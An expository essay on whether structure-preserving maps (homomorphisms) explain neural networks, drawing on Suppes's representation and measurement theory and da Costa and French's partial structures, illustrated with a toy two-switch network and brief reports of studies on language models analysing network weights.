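# Do structure-preserving maps explain what happens inside neural networks?

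## What it means to map a network onto a simpler structure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers usually propose a structure simpler than the network itself, such as an algorithm of a few steps or a diagram with a handful of boxes. They then try to show that states of the network correspond to parts of that structure in a way that preserves the relations among them. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a homomorphism. Philosophers of science studied these maps long before anyone applied them to neural networks, because they wanted to know how a scientific model represents part of the world. Patrick Suppes drew on representation theorems, which prove that every structure of one kind maps into a structure of another kind. Newton da Costa and Steven French later adapted the maps to models that leave open whether some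 relations hold.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed rule, often "replace a negative total with zero". The result is the unit's activation on that input. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the activations of the last layer are the output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights of an ordinary network. It adjusts them little by little until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough.

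A toy case has two light switches, each off (0) or on (1), and the task of reporting whether exactly one of them is on. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the switches, a network with two hidden units (units between input and output) can do it like this:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| Switches | Hidden activations | Output | Number on | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
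| 00 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 11 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | even |

At this size the weights are easy to read. The hidden layer counts the switches that are on, and the output is 1 when the count is one. But a different network gives the same four answers by adding *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Here *h*₁ is positive only when the first switch is on and the second is off, and *h*₂ is positive only in the reverse case. Both are 0 whether the switches are both off or both on, so this hidden layer doesn't count the switches.

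Many algorithms can solve the same task, so a network's success at a task does not show how the network does it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the field's motivation to this fact. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes the function a language model computes, which is enough to describe its behaviour, from the process that computes it, which an interpretation has to capture.

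A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, but reading them may not reveal what the network is for. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and with no means of running them. The model did local arithmetic well, and it inferred from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It was much worse at identifying what the networks were for. It guessed that a network that sorts satellite patches with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on CIFAR-10, a public image dataset that includes animal photographs. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a real CIFAR-10 classifier until it scored below chance, the model still offered CIFAR-10 as its best guess.

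Those are mostly single runs of one model without tools, and tools make a large difference. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write programs to analyze the weights of small networks. Astra passed all 448 test instances in which the weights alone determine the answer, such as finding the largest output that a six-layer network can produce over a range of inputs. Of its 243 failures on the other instances, 241 involved trained weights, and most of those also depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra could not see. A program can therefore often answer a precise question about a network from its weights. But the question of how a network solves its task only becomes precise once somebody proposes steps that the network might be carrying out.

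A network's steps are much easier to recover when its author had them in mind from the start. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) examines networks whose weights language models wrote directly, as programs for playing the video game Breakout. The network written by one model, Astra, uses only 4% of its weights, and those have a median size of 10. A network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Other models could translate Astra's network back into ordinary code, and one translation matched it in every game state. Nobody wrote such a program for a trained network, so the researcher has to propose a candidate.

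### Structures and the maps between them

A candidate and a network must be described in the same form before they can be compared. Logicians define a structure as a set of objects together with specified relations on them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) takes this definition as standard for this debate. It does not matter what the objects are made of or what a relation means. A relation is just the list of the pairs (or triples, and so on) of objects for which it holds. Many structures also have operations, which take one or more objects and return an object.

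The four switch settings form a structure once someone chooses a relation between them. Here, an arrow goes from one setting to another when turning on a single switch changes the first into the second. This gives four arrows: 00→01, 00→10, 01→11 and 10→11.

Now send each setting to the number of switches that are on. The four objects go to three (0, 1 and 2), and the new structure has the arrows 0→1 and 1→2. Every arrow between settings lands on an arrow between numbers, so the map preserves the relation. In general, a map *f* preserves a relation *R* when

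if *R*(*a*, *b*) holds, then *R*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds,

where *R*′ is the corresponding relation in the second structure. For an operation, preservation means that computing and then translating gives the same result as translating and then computing: *f*(*o*(*a*)) = *o*′(*f*(*a*)). These are the two conditions in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Homomorphism*, and a map that meets them is a homomorphism. It may send several objects to one, as counting does with 01 and 10.

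The counting map has a further property that the definition does not ask for. Wherever there is an arrow between two numbers, there was an arrow between any settings that map to them. Such a map reflects the relation:

if *R*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds, then *R*(*a*, *b*) holds.

A map can preserve arrows without reflecting them. Another map, for example, sends each setting to "odd" or "even" according to how many switches are on. Turning a switch on always changes odd to even or even to odd, so the new structure needs an arrow each way, and the map preserves all four original arrows. It does not reflect them, because there is an arrow from even to odd, but turning switches on cannot lead from 11, which is even, to 01, which is odd.

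The terms for this distinction are used inconsistently. *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism* (Pero and Suárez, 2015) criticises the philosopher Andreas Bartels's account of scientific models, partly because he used "homomorphism" for something stronger than the standard notion. According to Pero and Suárez, Bartels required a map to preserve structure ("completeness"), reflect it ("faithfulness") and reach every object in the second structure, whereas the standard definition requires only that it preserve structure. Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how closely a proposed explanation matches what a network does. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics also defines a "strong" homomorphism, which requires only that each arrow in the second structure come from at least one arrow in the first. The odd-or-even map meets that requirement but does not reflect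 structure.

An isomorphism pairs the objects one to one, with none left over on either side, and both preserves and reflects arrows. The four switch settings are isomorphic to a breakfast menu of plain toast, toast with butter, toast with jam, and toast with both, with an arrow wherever adding one topping turns the first item into the second. If the menu's arrows instead mean "costs less than", and butter is cheaper than jam, the same pairing still preserves all four switch arrows. It is then a one-to-one homomorphism but not an isomorphism, because the menu has an arrow from butter to jam while the settings have none from 01 to 10.

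The relations a map must preserve limit which pairings are possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* illustrates isomorphism by numbering the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, and notes that A could have been paired with any other number. That is true when the map doesn't have to preserve any relation. If alphabetical order has to match numerical order, there is only one way to pair the letters with the numbers.

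Choosing different relations can also change which of two maps does better. Counting did better than odd-or-even on the arrows, but only odd-or-even preserves the operation "flip the first switch", which always turns odd into even and even into odd. Counting doesn't preserve it because the flip takes 01 to 11 and 10 to 00, so a count of one would have to become both two and zero.

### Two questions about representation

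Suppose a researcher explains the first toy network with the recipe "count the switches that are on, and say yes if the count is one." We can ask whether the recipe represents the network, and also whether the network's hidden layer represents the number of switches that are on, which is a fact about the wall rather than the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes these questions. It defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and a pattern of activations as a representation when it corresponds in an appropriate way to features of the input, and through them to the outside world.

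In scientific representation, a model stands for a target so that people can reason about the target through it. Here the recipe would be the model and the network the target. The philosophers' debate about structure-preserving maps is about this relation, and a claim to have explained a network depends on it.

Whether the hidden layer represents the switches depends on what counts as an internal representation. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle, the state inside the system that does the encoding, from the content, the outside condition it encodes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort views on what makes a vehicle a representation into three levels. On the loosest, any state that carries information about something represents it. The middle level requires the information to be useful to the system, or in a format that later stages could use. The strictest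 requires the system to actually use it. If the toy network had a third hidden unit that copied the first switch but had zero weight in the output, the unit's activation would carry readable information that the network doesn't use. The strictest level is the useful one for explaining a mechanism. On that level, an internal representation is a state or direction inside a network that carries information the network uses.

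The two questions are separate but related. The recipe's first box is labeled "count", and a researcher can justify that label only if the hidden layer tracks the number of switches.

Algebra has a third use of the word "representation". A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand, and a group representation is a homomorphism from a group to invertible matrices. For example, each turn of the hand maps to the matrix that rotates the plane by the same angle, and doing two turns in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This sense is hard to set aside because trained networks come so close to it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know* (2026) cites networks that do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, in "Fourier space", which means they use waves and rotations. It gives them as a case where the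 learned algorithm looks nothing like the classical one.

### Reasoning about one thing by way of another

Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, introduced the term "surrogative reasoning" for drawing conclusions about one thing by reasoning about another that stands in for it, as people do with maps, models and diagrams. Contessa (2007), in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, compares the map of the London Underground with its logo. Both stand for the network of trains, but only the map helps anyone get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. A map can support such reasoning and still mislead. A traveller using a 1930s map would infer that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus. Contessa calls this inference valid, because it follows from the map as people normally read it, but no longer sound, because the Victoria Line now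 connects the two stations.

Shared structure seems to explain why we can reason about a stand-in and reach conclusions about its target, as Swoyer proposed. Which conclusions we can draw depends on whether the map preserves or reflects a relation. If a map from target to diagram preserves a relation, every arrow in the target shows up in the diagram, so a missing arrow in the diagram means a missing arrow in the target. The odd-or-even diagram has no arrow from even to even, and turning on one switch never leads from an even setting to another even one. Concluding that an arrow in the diagram also holds in the target requires a map that reflects the relation. The diagram has an arrow from even to odd, for example, but 11 cannot become 01 by turning on a switch.

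Maps that preserve operations are more useful, which is much of their appeal for neural networks, since a layer is an operation on activations. If the map preserves the operation, a researcher can run the simpler calculation and know what the network's result will be once it is translated into the simpler structure. Causal abstraction requires this to hold also for states that the researcher sets by hand. Work on circuits applies a similar idea to a chosen subset of a network's parts.

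But the breakfast menu is isomorphic to the switch settings, and nobody would say that it represents them, let alone explains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pendulum, which has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit. Structure alone therefore cannot determine which of the two a model is about. Isomorphism is also symmetric, whereas a model is about its target without the target being about the model. Pero and Suárez agree with one of their referees that a physical thing counts as a structure only under a description, and that many descriptions will fit. Even though a neural network consists of numbers and operations to begin with, someone still has to decide whether the objects are inputs, single activations or whole layers, and which relations matter. The counting and odd-or-even maps show how much depends on those choices.

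A map can even be correct without showing how a network computes its outputs. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that the list of a network's inputs and outputs, treated as a model with two variables, is a causal abstraction of the network. Both toy networks map onto the same list. A map from the hidden layer to the count does distinguish them. It exists for the first network but cannot exist for the second, because "both off" and "both on" produce identical hidden activations there. If the map also includes the input layer, however, the count can be recovered from both networks.

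In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins defends the structural approach but holds that a transfer of structure by isomorphism or homomorphism is necessary but not sufficient for a representation to succeed. For neural networks, the question is what a researcher must add to such a map before it explains anything.

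## Suppes on representation theorems and what makes them informative

In measurement, people clearly do learn something from a structure-preserving map. A carpenter measures some planks, adds up the numbers, and knows how far the planks will reach without laying them end to end. The Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes spent about half a century working out what justifies this. His answer was that the planks and the numbers provably share a structure. The details of the proofs matter because some maps from planks to numbers also preserve structure but are worthless.

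### Theories, models and representation theorems

Suppes (1960), in *A Comparison of the Meaning and Uses of Models in Mathematics*, took his notion of a model from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory is a set of sentences, and a model of the theory is a structure that makes those sentences true. For example, here is a theory with two sentences:

- If *a* is at least as long as *b*, and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*.
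- For any *a* and *b*, either *a* is at least as long as *b* or *b* is at least as long as *a*.

A box of rods is a model of this theory. So is a class of children, if we read "long" as "tall", and so is a set of numbers with the relation ≥. Suppes calls all of these "weak orderings", where "weak" means that ties are possible.

Suppes thought that the wording of a complex theory usually gives little insight into it, and that the best insight comes from proving a representation theorem about its models. Let M be the set of all models of the theory and B some distinguished subset of M. A representation theorem states that every model in M is isomorphic to a model in B. Suppes gives this definition in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure* (1988) and repeats it in *Representation and Invariance of Scientific Structures* (2002).

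His favourite example is Cayley's theorem, which states that every group is isomorphic to a group of transformations, or one-to-one functions from a set onto itself. The axioms for a group do not mention functions. They require, roughly, that its elements can be combined and undone, like the turns of a clock hand. The proof sends each element *g* to the function "combine with *g*". So anyone who understands how transformations combine also understands how the elements of any group combine.

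But the bare definition allows B to be the whole of M. Every model is isomorphic to itself, so the theorem is then true but uninformative. Suppes himself calls such a theorem trivial, and adds that the interest of any representation theorem depends entirely on how significant B is to our intuition. His 1960 definition also allowed this case, because it required only a class of models such that every model is isomorphic to a member of the class, and the class of all models qualifies. His examples in that paper were not trivial, so he probably had the restriction in mind already. The later definition makes it explicit by requiring a class that is "distinguished for some intuitively clear conceptual reason".

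Making B smaller than M isn't enough to make a representation theorem informative. Someone could sort all the models into families of isomorphic ones and pick one model from each family at random. Every model would then be isomorphic to one of those picked, but we would have learned nothing about the models. This example is not from Suppes, but it shows why he has to appeal to significance rather than size. The members of B have to be things we already understand on other grounds, such as transformations or numbers. Suppes offers no formal test for this.

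### Measuring rods

Suppose we have three rods. Rods *p* and *q* are equally long, and *r* is as long as *p* and *q* laid end to end. Suppes proves that for any finite weak ordering there is a function φ from the objects to numbers such that

φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*) if and only if *a* is at least as long as *b*.

The proof gives a procedure for assigning the numbers. We put objects that tie into the same group, order the groups from shortest to longest, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here *p* and *q* get 1, and *r* gets 2.

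Since *p* and *q* share a number, φ is not an isomorphism. Suppes calls it a homomorphism, but his "if and only if" requires the map to reflect the relation as well as preserve it. He says in a footnote that algebraists usually require only preservation, but that his definition is more satisfactory for measurement and other uses in the philosophy of science.

He doesn't explain why in the footnote, but a constant map makes the reason clear. If we assign the number 7 to every rod, then 7 ≥ 7 holds whenever *a* is at least as long as *b*, so the map preserves the ordering. The same would be true for any objects and any comparisons, so we learn nothing about these rods from it. Suppes's definition rules the map out because φ(*p*) ≥ φ(*r*) although *p* is not at least as long as *r*. A constant map satisfies the definition only if all the objects tie, in which case it represents their order correctly.

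Under the stronger requirement, the existence of a map is also evidence about the rods. Suppose somebody compares three sticks by eye and judges *a* longer than *b*, *b* longer than *c*, and *c* longer than *a*. No numbers can reflect those judgments, since φ(*a*) would have to be greater than itself. So if a suitable φ exists, the comparisons contain no such circle. Suppes makes a similar point about bisection experiments, in which people pick, say, the tone that seems halfway between two others. His axioms for bisection imply checks that experimenters should make before claiming that a numerical scale exists, and he complains that published experiments have often ignored these checks.

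With infinitely many objects, consistent comparisons may have no numerical representation. Suppes gives the example of ordering all pairs of real numbers as a dictionary orders words: by the first number, and by the second only when the first numbers tie. If φ represented this ordering, then for each first number *x* it would send (*x*, 0) and (*x*, 1) to two different numbers with an interval between them, and the intervals for different values of *x* could not overlap. There would be uncountably many of these intervals, one for each *x*. But each would contain a fraction that none of the others contains, and there are only countably many fractions. So no such φ exists, and the theorem about finite orderings depends on their being finite.

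So far φ has told us only about order. To add lengths, we need it to respect joining as well. Write *a*∘*b* for the rod made by laying *a* and *b* end to end, and require

φ(*a*∘*b*) = φ(*a*) + φ(*b*).

Numbering the rods 1, 1 and 50 would represent their order correctly but fail this new condition, because *r* is as long as *p*∘*q*, so its number has to be twice the number of *p*. The numbering 1, 1 and 2 meets the condition. Joining *p* to *r* then gives 1 + 2 = 3, and so does joining *q* to *r*, so the two pairs must be equally long, even if nobody has compared them. For Suppes, the great significance of such a map is that we can use familiar methods of calculation to infer facts about physical things.

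Setting φ to 0 for every rod gives a worthless map here too. This map satisfies the addition law because 0 = 0 + 0, and it preserves the ordering because it is constant. By the standard definition, it is therefore a homomorphism from the rods, with both their ordering and their joining, to the numbers. Requiring a map to preserve joining as well as ordering does not rule out the zero map.

Suppes doesn't discuss the measure that assigns 0 to everything, but two of his conditions together exclude it. He compares sets of rods instead of single rods, so joining becomes the union of two sets with no rod in common. He defines an additive measure as a function that gives the empty set 0, gives no set a negative number, and adds up over such unions. The zero measure satisfies this definition. But his theorem guarantees an additive measure μ for which μ(*A*) ≥ μ(*B*) if and only if *A* is at least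 as long as *B*, and one of his axioms is that the empty set is not at least as long as the set of all the rods. If every set measured 0, the first condition would make the empty set at least as long as the set of all the rods, which contradicts the axiom. Both conditions are necessary. Without the axiom, a collection of rods with no length would qualify, and 0 would be the right measure for it.

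The book's version of the theorem covers only sets of equal rods, like a laboratory's set of standard weights. Suppes and others developed a more general theory elsewhere that covers unequal rods such as *p* and *r*.

### How much a representation fixes

Several numberings usually pass the same test, and Suppes wanted to know how much they can differ. For the ordering of our three rods, both 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 50 are correct, as is any other assignment that gives *p* and *q* the same number and *r* a higher one. In a uniqueness theorem for this case, Suppes proves that any two representations of a finite weak ordering differ only by a change that keeps the numbers in order. If φ also has to respect joining, we can only multiply every number by the same positive constant, as when we convert feet to inches.

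Suppes sorts kinds of measurement by the changes they allow:

| Scale | Allowed changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | none | counting |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | mass, distance |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, then add any number | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | phone numbers |

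The fewer changes a representation allows, the more it fixes. Suppes counts a statement about the numbers as empirically meaningful only if every allowed change preserves its truth value. "The number of *r* is twice the number of *p*" passes this test if φ respects joining, but fails if φ respects only order. If the constant map counted as a representation of the ordering, even "*r* has a higher number than *p*" would fail, because it would be false under that map.

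This rule is easy to break without noticing. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose test only ranks people by intellectual ability. The psychologist proposes that whoever has the lower ratio of test score to age also has the lower IQ. A seven-year-old who scores 3 and a twelve-year-old who scores 7 would refute this if the younger child's IQ is at least as high as the older one's, because 3/7 is less than 7/12. But a test that only ranks people could just as well have given the younger child a 6. The younger child's ratio would then be 6/7, which is more than 7/12, and the same two children would no longer refute the hypothesis, even though nothing about them has changed.

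The same check applies to the toy network that counts how many of two switches are on. Doubling all the weights and constants in its hidden layer and halving its output weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, but raises the first hidden unit's activation with both switches on from 2 to 4. That is still twice its activation with one switch on. A claim about the ratio therefore remains true after the change, but a claim about the size of the activation does not.

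Suppes points out that uniqueness theorems apply only once somebody has decided which relations and operations on numbers to use. We matched joining with addition, but we could instead match it with multiplication, giving *p* and *q* the number 2 and *r* the number 4. Then φ(*p*∘*q*) = 2 × 2 = 4, the number we gave *r*. Replacing every number *n* by 2ⁿ turns the additive representation into this one. Suppes says there is no mathematical basis for choosing between the two.

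Suppes goes further in a footnote in the 2002 book. He writes that someone can construct a numerical representation of any finite structure in a more or less arbitrary way, but that such a representation will be of little if any scientific interest. In his view, only representations that reflect an actual measurement procedure, perhaps somewhat idealized, matter. This is close to an objection that Ghins, in *Models, truth and realism*, credits to Max Newman, that we can learn only how many objects there are from isomorphism alone. Suppes therefore did not think a proof could make a representation informative by itself, because the relations among the rods have to come from somebody comparing them.

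### Where the target's structure comes from

Philosophers often credit Suppes with a simpler view of representation than he held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists his 2002 book among works that require a model and its target to be isomorphic. Ghins reads the book as defining representation as an isomorphism, or at least a homomorphism, between structures. Isomorphism is Suppes's main formal tool, but his chapter on representation starts from the ordinary sense of the word, "an image, model, or reproduction", and also treats the definition of new concepts as a way of representing them. In his writing on measurement, the map connects one model to another. He maps an "empirical model" of the rods to numbers, and he describes this model as an abstraction from most of the details of measuring the rods.

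Suppes's fullest account of how to get from the world to such a model is in *Models of Data* (1962), which works through a psychology experiment. A person sits in front of two keys. On each of 600 trials, a signal comes on, the person presses one of the keys, and then a light comes on above one of them. Suppes and the psychologist W. K. Estes had a theory about how the lights affect which key people press. If the chance of pressing a key is *p*, a light above that key raises it to (1 − θ)*p* + θ for the next trial, and a light above the other key lowers it to (1 − θ)*p*. The rate of learning, θ, is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.1, a chance of 0.5 rises to 0.55 or falls to 0.45.

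No record of the experiment could be isomorphic to a model of this theory. The theory's models contain infinite sequences of trials, and they contain θ, which nobody can observe. So Suppes puts other models in between. The experimenter writes down which key the person pressed and which light came on, and ignores facial expressions, movements and even how long the person took to choose. With 40 people, this gives 40 lists of 600 pairs. (In 1960 Suppes had tried a different definition, which included every possible list along with a probability for each. He already thought then that it was too far removed from the experiment.)

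The lists count as a model of the data only after they pass statistical tests. If the experimenter intended the left light to follow 60% of presses of the left key, the rate should be close to 60% for each person throughout the session and should not depend on earlier trials. Suppes warns that experimenters were careless about this. Some arranged for the light to follow exactly six out of every ten presses, a pattern that would almost never arise by chance over a long series.

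The experimenter uses the theory only after this, looking for the value of θ that makes the recorded responses most probable and checking how well the theory fits with that value. This check assesses statistical fit and requires no isomorphism between the theory's model and the data.

Suppes insists that the tests on the data do not depend on the theory. They check whether the experiment was well run, not whether the learning theory has merit. This matters because an experimenter who could adjust the data until the theory fitted would learn nothing from the fit. But the independence is only partial. Suppes also limits a model of the data to aspects of the experiment that have a counterpart in the theory, so the theory still influences what gets recorded. For example, these 40 lists leave out how long people take to choose, even if that time matters.

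Suppes places questions of experimental design, such as which key to put on the left for which person, below the models of the data. Conditions that no formal model covers, like loud noises and bad smells, are at the bottom. In the 2002 book he describes the whole process as putting experience through a "conceptual grinder" that is often too coarse. In *The Structure of Theories and the Analysis of Data* he adds that scientists treat what comes out as incorrigible. He means this as a point about method, not a claim that perception is certain.

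Muller (2009), in *Reflections on the Revolution at Stanford*, credits Suppes with a revolution in how philosophers think about theories, but does not think it settled what a scientific theory is. He asks, among other things, how theories relate to the actual things they are about if theories are sets of structures. Models of data suggest a partial reply, which is that a procedure for recording those things provides the link, without a further map. That reply is a reconstruction, and it depends heavily on whether the procedure was a good one.

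Recording a neural network's activations is unusually easy, because they are already numbers and a researcher can copy all of them. The rest of Suppes's advice still applies. Before researchers ask whether a proposed algorithm fits, they can settle which activations to record, on which inputs, and what would make the records acceptable. They may also know some relations among the activations and not others. Suppes's definitions don't allow for this, because they require each relation either to hold or to fail for any given objects. Da Costa and French dropped that requirement.

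## Da Costa and French on partial structures

Newton da Costa, a Brazilian logician, and Steven French, a philosopher of science at Leeds, wanted a notion of structure that suits research in progress. Scientists have usually established some relations among the things they study and ruled out others, and they don't yet know whether the rest hold.

A model is often worth having because it may resemble what it represents in ways we haven't yet checked. Physicists who picture a gas as a crowd of billiard balls know that atoms move and collide somewhat as the balls do, and that atoms, unlike the balls, have no colour. They can then check whether atoms share the balls' other properties. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the known similarities the positive part of the analogy, the known differences the negative part, and the properties still to be checked the neutral part. In *Models, Theories,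 and Structures*, Da Costa and French (2000) built the neutral part into the structure itself, in response to Ernan McMullin's 1968 complaint that logicians ignore how science develops over time.

### Relations with a part left open

Da Costa had introduced partial structures in 1986 with Irene Mikenberg and Rolando Chuaqui. For a set of objects *D*, a partial relation between two objects is a triple

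*R* = ⟨*R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃⟩,

where *R*₁ contains the pairs for which the relation holds, *R*₂ the pairs for which it fails, and *R*₃ the pairs for which the question is open. Every pair of objects from *D* belongs to exactly one of the three. A partial structure is a set of objects together with partial relations on it. If *R*₃ is empty for every relation, we are back to an ordinary structure.

Suppose a researcher half understands a network with four components. A and B are in the first layer, C is in the second, and D produces the output. Connections may skip a layer. The researcher is studying the relation "directly affects", where *x* directly affects *y* if setting *x* to a different value, while holding everything else except *y* fixed, changes *y* on at least one input.

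Four components make 16 ordered pairs. The wiring rules out 11 of them, because no component affects itself, its neighbour in the same layer, or an earlier layer. The researcher has also run three interventions, on every input the network can receive. Changing A altered C, and changing C altered D, but changing B never altered D directly. Nobody has tested whether B affects C or whether A affects D directly. So the partial relation is

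*R*₁ = {(A, C), (C, D)}
*R*₂ = {(B, D)} and the 11 pairs that the wiring rules out
*R*₃ = {(B, C), (A, D)}.

Each open pair could turn out either way, which gives four ways to complete the structure.

| Does B affect C? | Does A affect D directly? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | A works through C, and B is idle |
| yes | no | C combines A and B, and D depends only on C |
| no | yes | D combines C with A, and B is idle |
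| yes | yes | C combines A and B, and D combines the result with A |

All four explanations are compatible with what the researcher knows, but any explanation that has D read B directly or leaves out C is incompatible with it.

Da Costa and his co-authors use these completions to define a weaker kind of truth. A structure is "normal" for a partial structure 𝒜 if it has the same objects, keeps everything in *R*₁ and *R*₂ as it was, and settles everything in *R*₃. Then

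a sentence *s* is quasi-true in 𝒜 if *s* is true in at least one structure that is normal for 𝒜.

"B is idle" is quasi-true of the network, because the first and third rows make it true, but "B affects C" is also quasi-true. Carnier proves in *A Partial Model Theory and Some of Its Applications* that a sentence and its negation can both be quasi-true, though they can never both be quasi-false. Their conjunction is never quasi-true, because no single completion makes both true. Calling an explanation quasi-true therefore means only that nothing known so far rules it out.

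French (2021), in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, strengthens the definition by requiring a normal structure to also make true a stock of sentences that scientists already accept. Suppose the researcher changes B, lets the rest of the computation run, and sees the output change. The change must have travelled from B to D, but it cannot have gone directly, and the wiring rules out a route through A. The researcher can therefore infer that B affects C without having tested that pair. Only the second and fourth rows remain, and "B is idle" is now quasi-false.

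### The cost of leaving things open

Bueno, French and Ladyman (2002), in *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical*, defined the maps that go with these structures. A function *f* from the objects of one partial structure to the objects of another is a partial homomorphism if, for all *x* and *y*,

if (*x*, *y*) is in *R*₁, then (*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is in *R*′₁, and
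if (*x*, *y*) is in *R*₂, then (*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is in *R*′₂.

The map is a partial isomorphism if it also pairs the objects one to one, with none left over, and both conditions hold in reverse.

Bueno and colleagues say that a partial homomorphism becomes an ordinary one when no pair is left open. In fact it becomes the stronger kind that Suppes preferred, because if every pair is in either *R*₁ or *R*₂, a map that preserves both lists both preserves and reflects the relation. Preserving both lists also excludes the constant maps that caused trouble in measurement. A constant map sends every pair to the same pair, so once the researcher has confirmed one dependency and excluded another, that pair would have to be in both *R*′₁ and *R*′₂, which is impossible.

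Carnier defines a homomorphism differently, as a map that preserves *R*₁ and *R*₃ instead. When no pairs are open, this reduces to the algebraists' weaker notion. But it also requires every open pair to map to an open pair, so a partly understood network could never map onto a finished diagram, which has no open pairs. The 2002 definition therefore suits our purpose better.

Take a diagram with three boxes and two arrows, inputs → middle → output, and nothing open. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign the four components to the three boxes. How many of them are partial homomorphisms depends on what the researcher has settled:

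| What the researcher has settled | Settled pairs | Assignments that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 81 |
| the wiring | 11 | 22 |
| the two confirmed effects | 2 | 3 |
| the wiring and the two confirmed effects | 13 | 1 |
| all of these, and that B does not directly affect D | 14 | 1 |

In the first row, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are both empty, so there are no conditions to break and all 81 assignments qualify. So would every assignment to any other diagram, so we learn nothing about the network here from the existence of a partial homomorphism. In the last row, the only assignment left sends A and B to "inputs", C to "middle" and D to "output", as we would hope.

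So a partial homomorphism is informative only to the extent that people have settled facts about the target. But the number of settled pairs is a poor measure of how informative it is. The two confirmed effects rule out more alternatives than all 11 exclusions that follow from the wiring alone. The last exclusion makes no difference for this diagram, but it rules out a rival diagram with an extra arrow from "inputs" to "output", which would otherwise have fitted under the same assignment.

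For the surviving assignment to still work once the open pairs are settled, B must affect C, because the diagram has an arrow from "inputs" to "middle". A must also not affect D directly, because the diagram has no arrow from "inputs" to "output". The map therefore fits only the second of the four explanations, and two further interventions could refute it.

Knowing less about the network makes a map easier to find, but leaving arrows undecided in the diagram makes one harder to find. If the diagram left the arrow from "inputs" to "middle" undecided, this assignment would fail, because the confirmed pair (A, C) would have no confirmed arrow to map to.

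Lutz (2015) shows in *Partial Model Theory as Model Theory* that partial structures, their maps and quasi-truth can all be translated into the standard theory of structures, so they require no new mathematics. In the network example, we could treat "known to affect" and "known not to affect" as two ordinary relations. A partial homomorphism is then a map that preserves both. If nobody knows anything, both relations are empty, so every function trivially preserves them.

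Partial structures also handle some kinds of ignorance badly. Carnier discusses Lutz's objection that, under the usual definition, we either know a function's value for given objects exactly or know nothing about it. But a researcher may know that a unit's activation stays between 0 and 1 without knowing its exact value. Carnier proposes treating the function as a partial relation between objects and values, so that some values can be ruled out while others remain open.

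### London's model of liquid helium

Bueno and colleagues wanted partial homomorphisms as well as partial isomorphisms for two reasons. First, an isomorphism requires the same number of objects on both sides, but a model of some measurements usually has a different number of objects from the theory it supports. Second, physicists tend to borrow only part of a piece of mathematics, and the "surplus" can turn out to be useful later. For example, Dirac's equation for the electron contained mathematical structure with no obvious physical meaning, which physicists eventually interpreted as describing positrons.

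Their main example is the physicist Fritz London's work on liquid helium. Below about 2.19 degrees above absolute zero, helium conducts heat many times better than copper and flows with almost no viscosity. Tiny differences in temperature make it surge, which physicists call the fountain effect. Its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, peaks sharply at the temperature where this behavior begins.

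In 1938 London proposed treating liquid helium as an ideal gas that obeys Bose–Einstein statistics, the rules for counting the states of one class of identical particles. Einstein had shown in the 1920s that below a certain temperature the atoms of such a gas should pile up at zero velocity, even with no forces pulling them together. Most physicists thought this condensation was purely imaginary. London noticed that it would put a kink in the graph of the gas's specific heat, much like the one in helium's. He also calculated a transition temperature fairly close to the measured one.

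Bueno and colleagues sort the comparison between gas and liquid as follows:

- *R*₁, what carried over: helium's viscosity is of a kind normally found in gases.
- *R*₂, what did not: atoms in a liquid exert forces on each other, which London's model ignores. The gas also has a third-order transition and helium a second-order one, a difference in how abruptly their properties change.
- *R*₃, what was open at first: the fountain effect. London later explained it as a kind of pump driven by heat.

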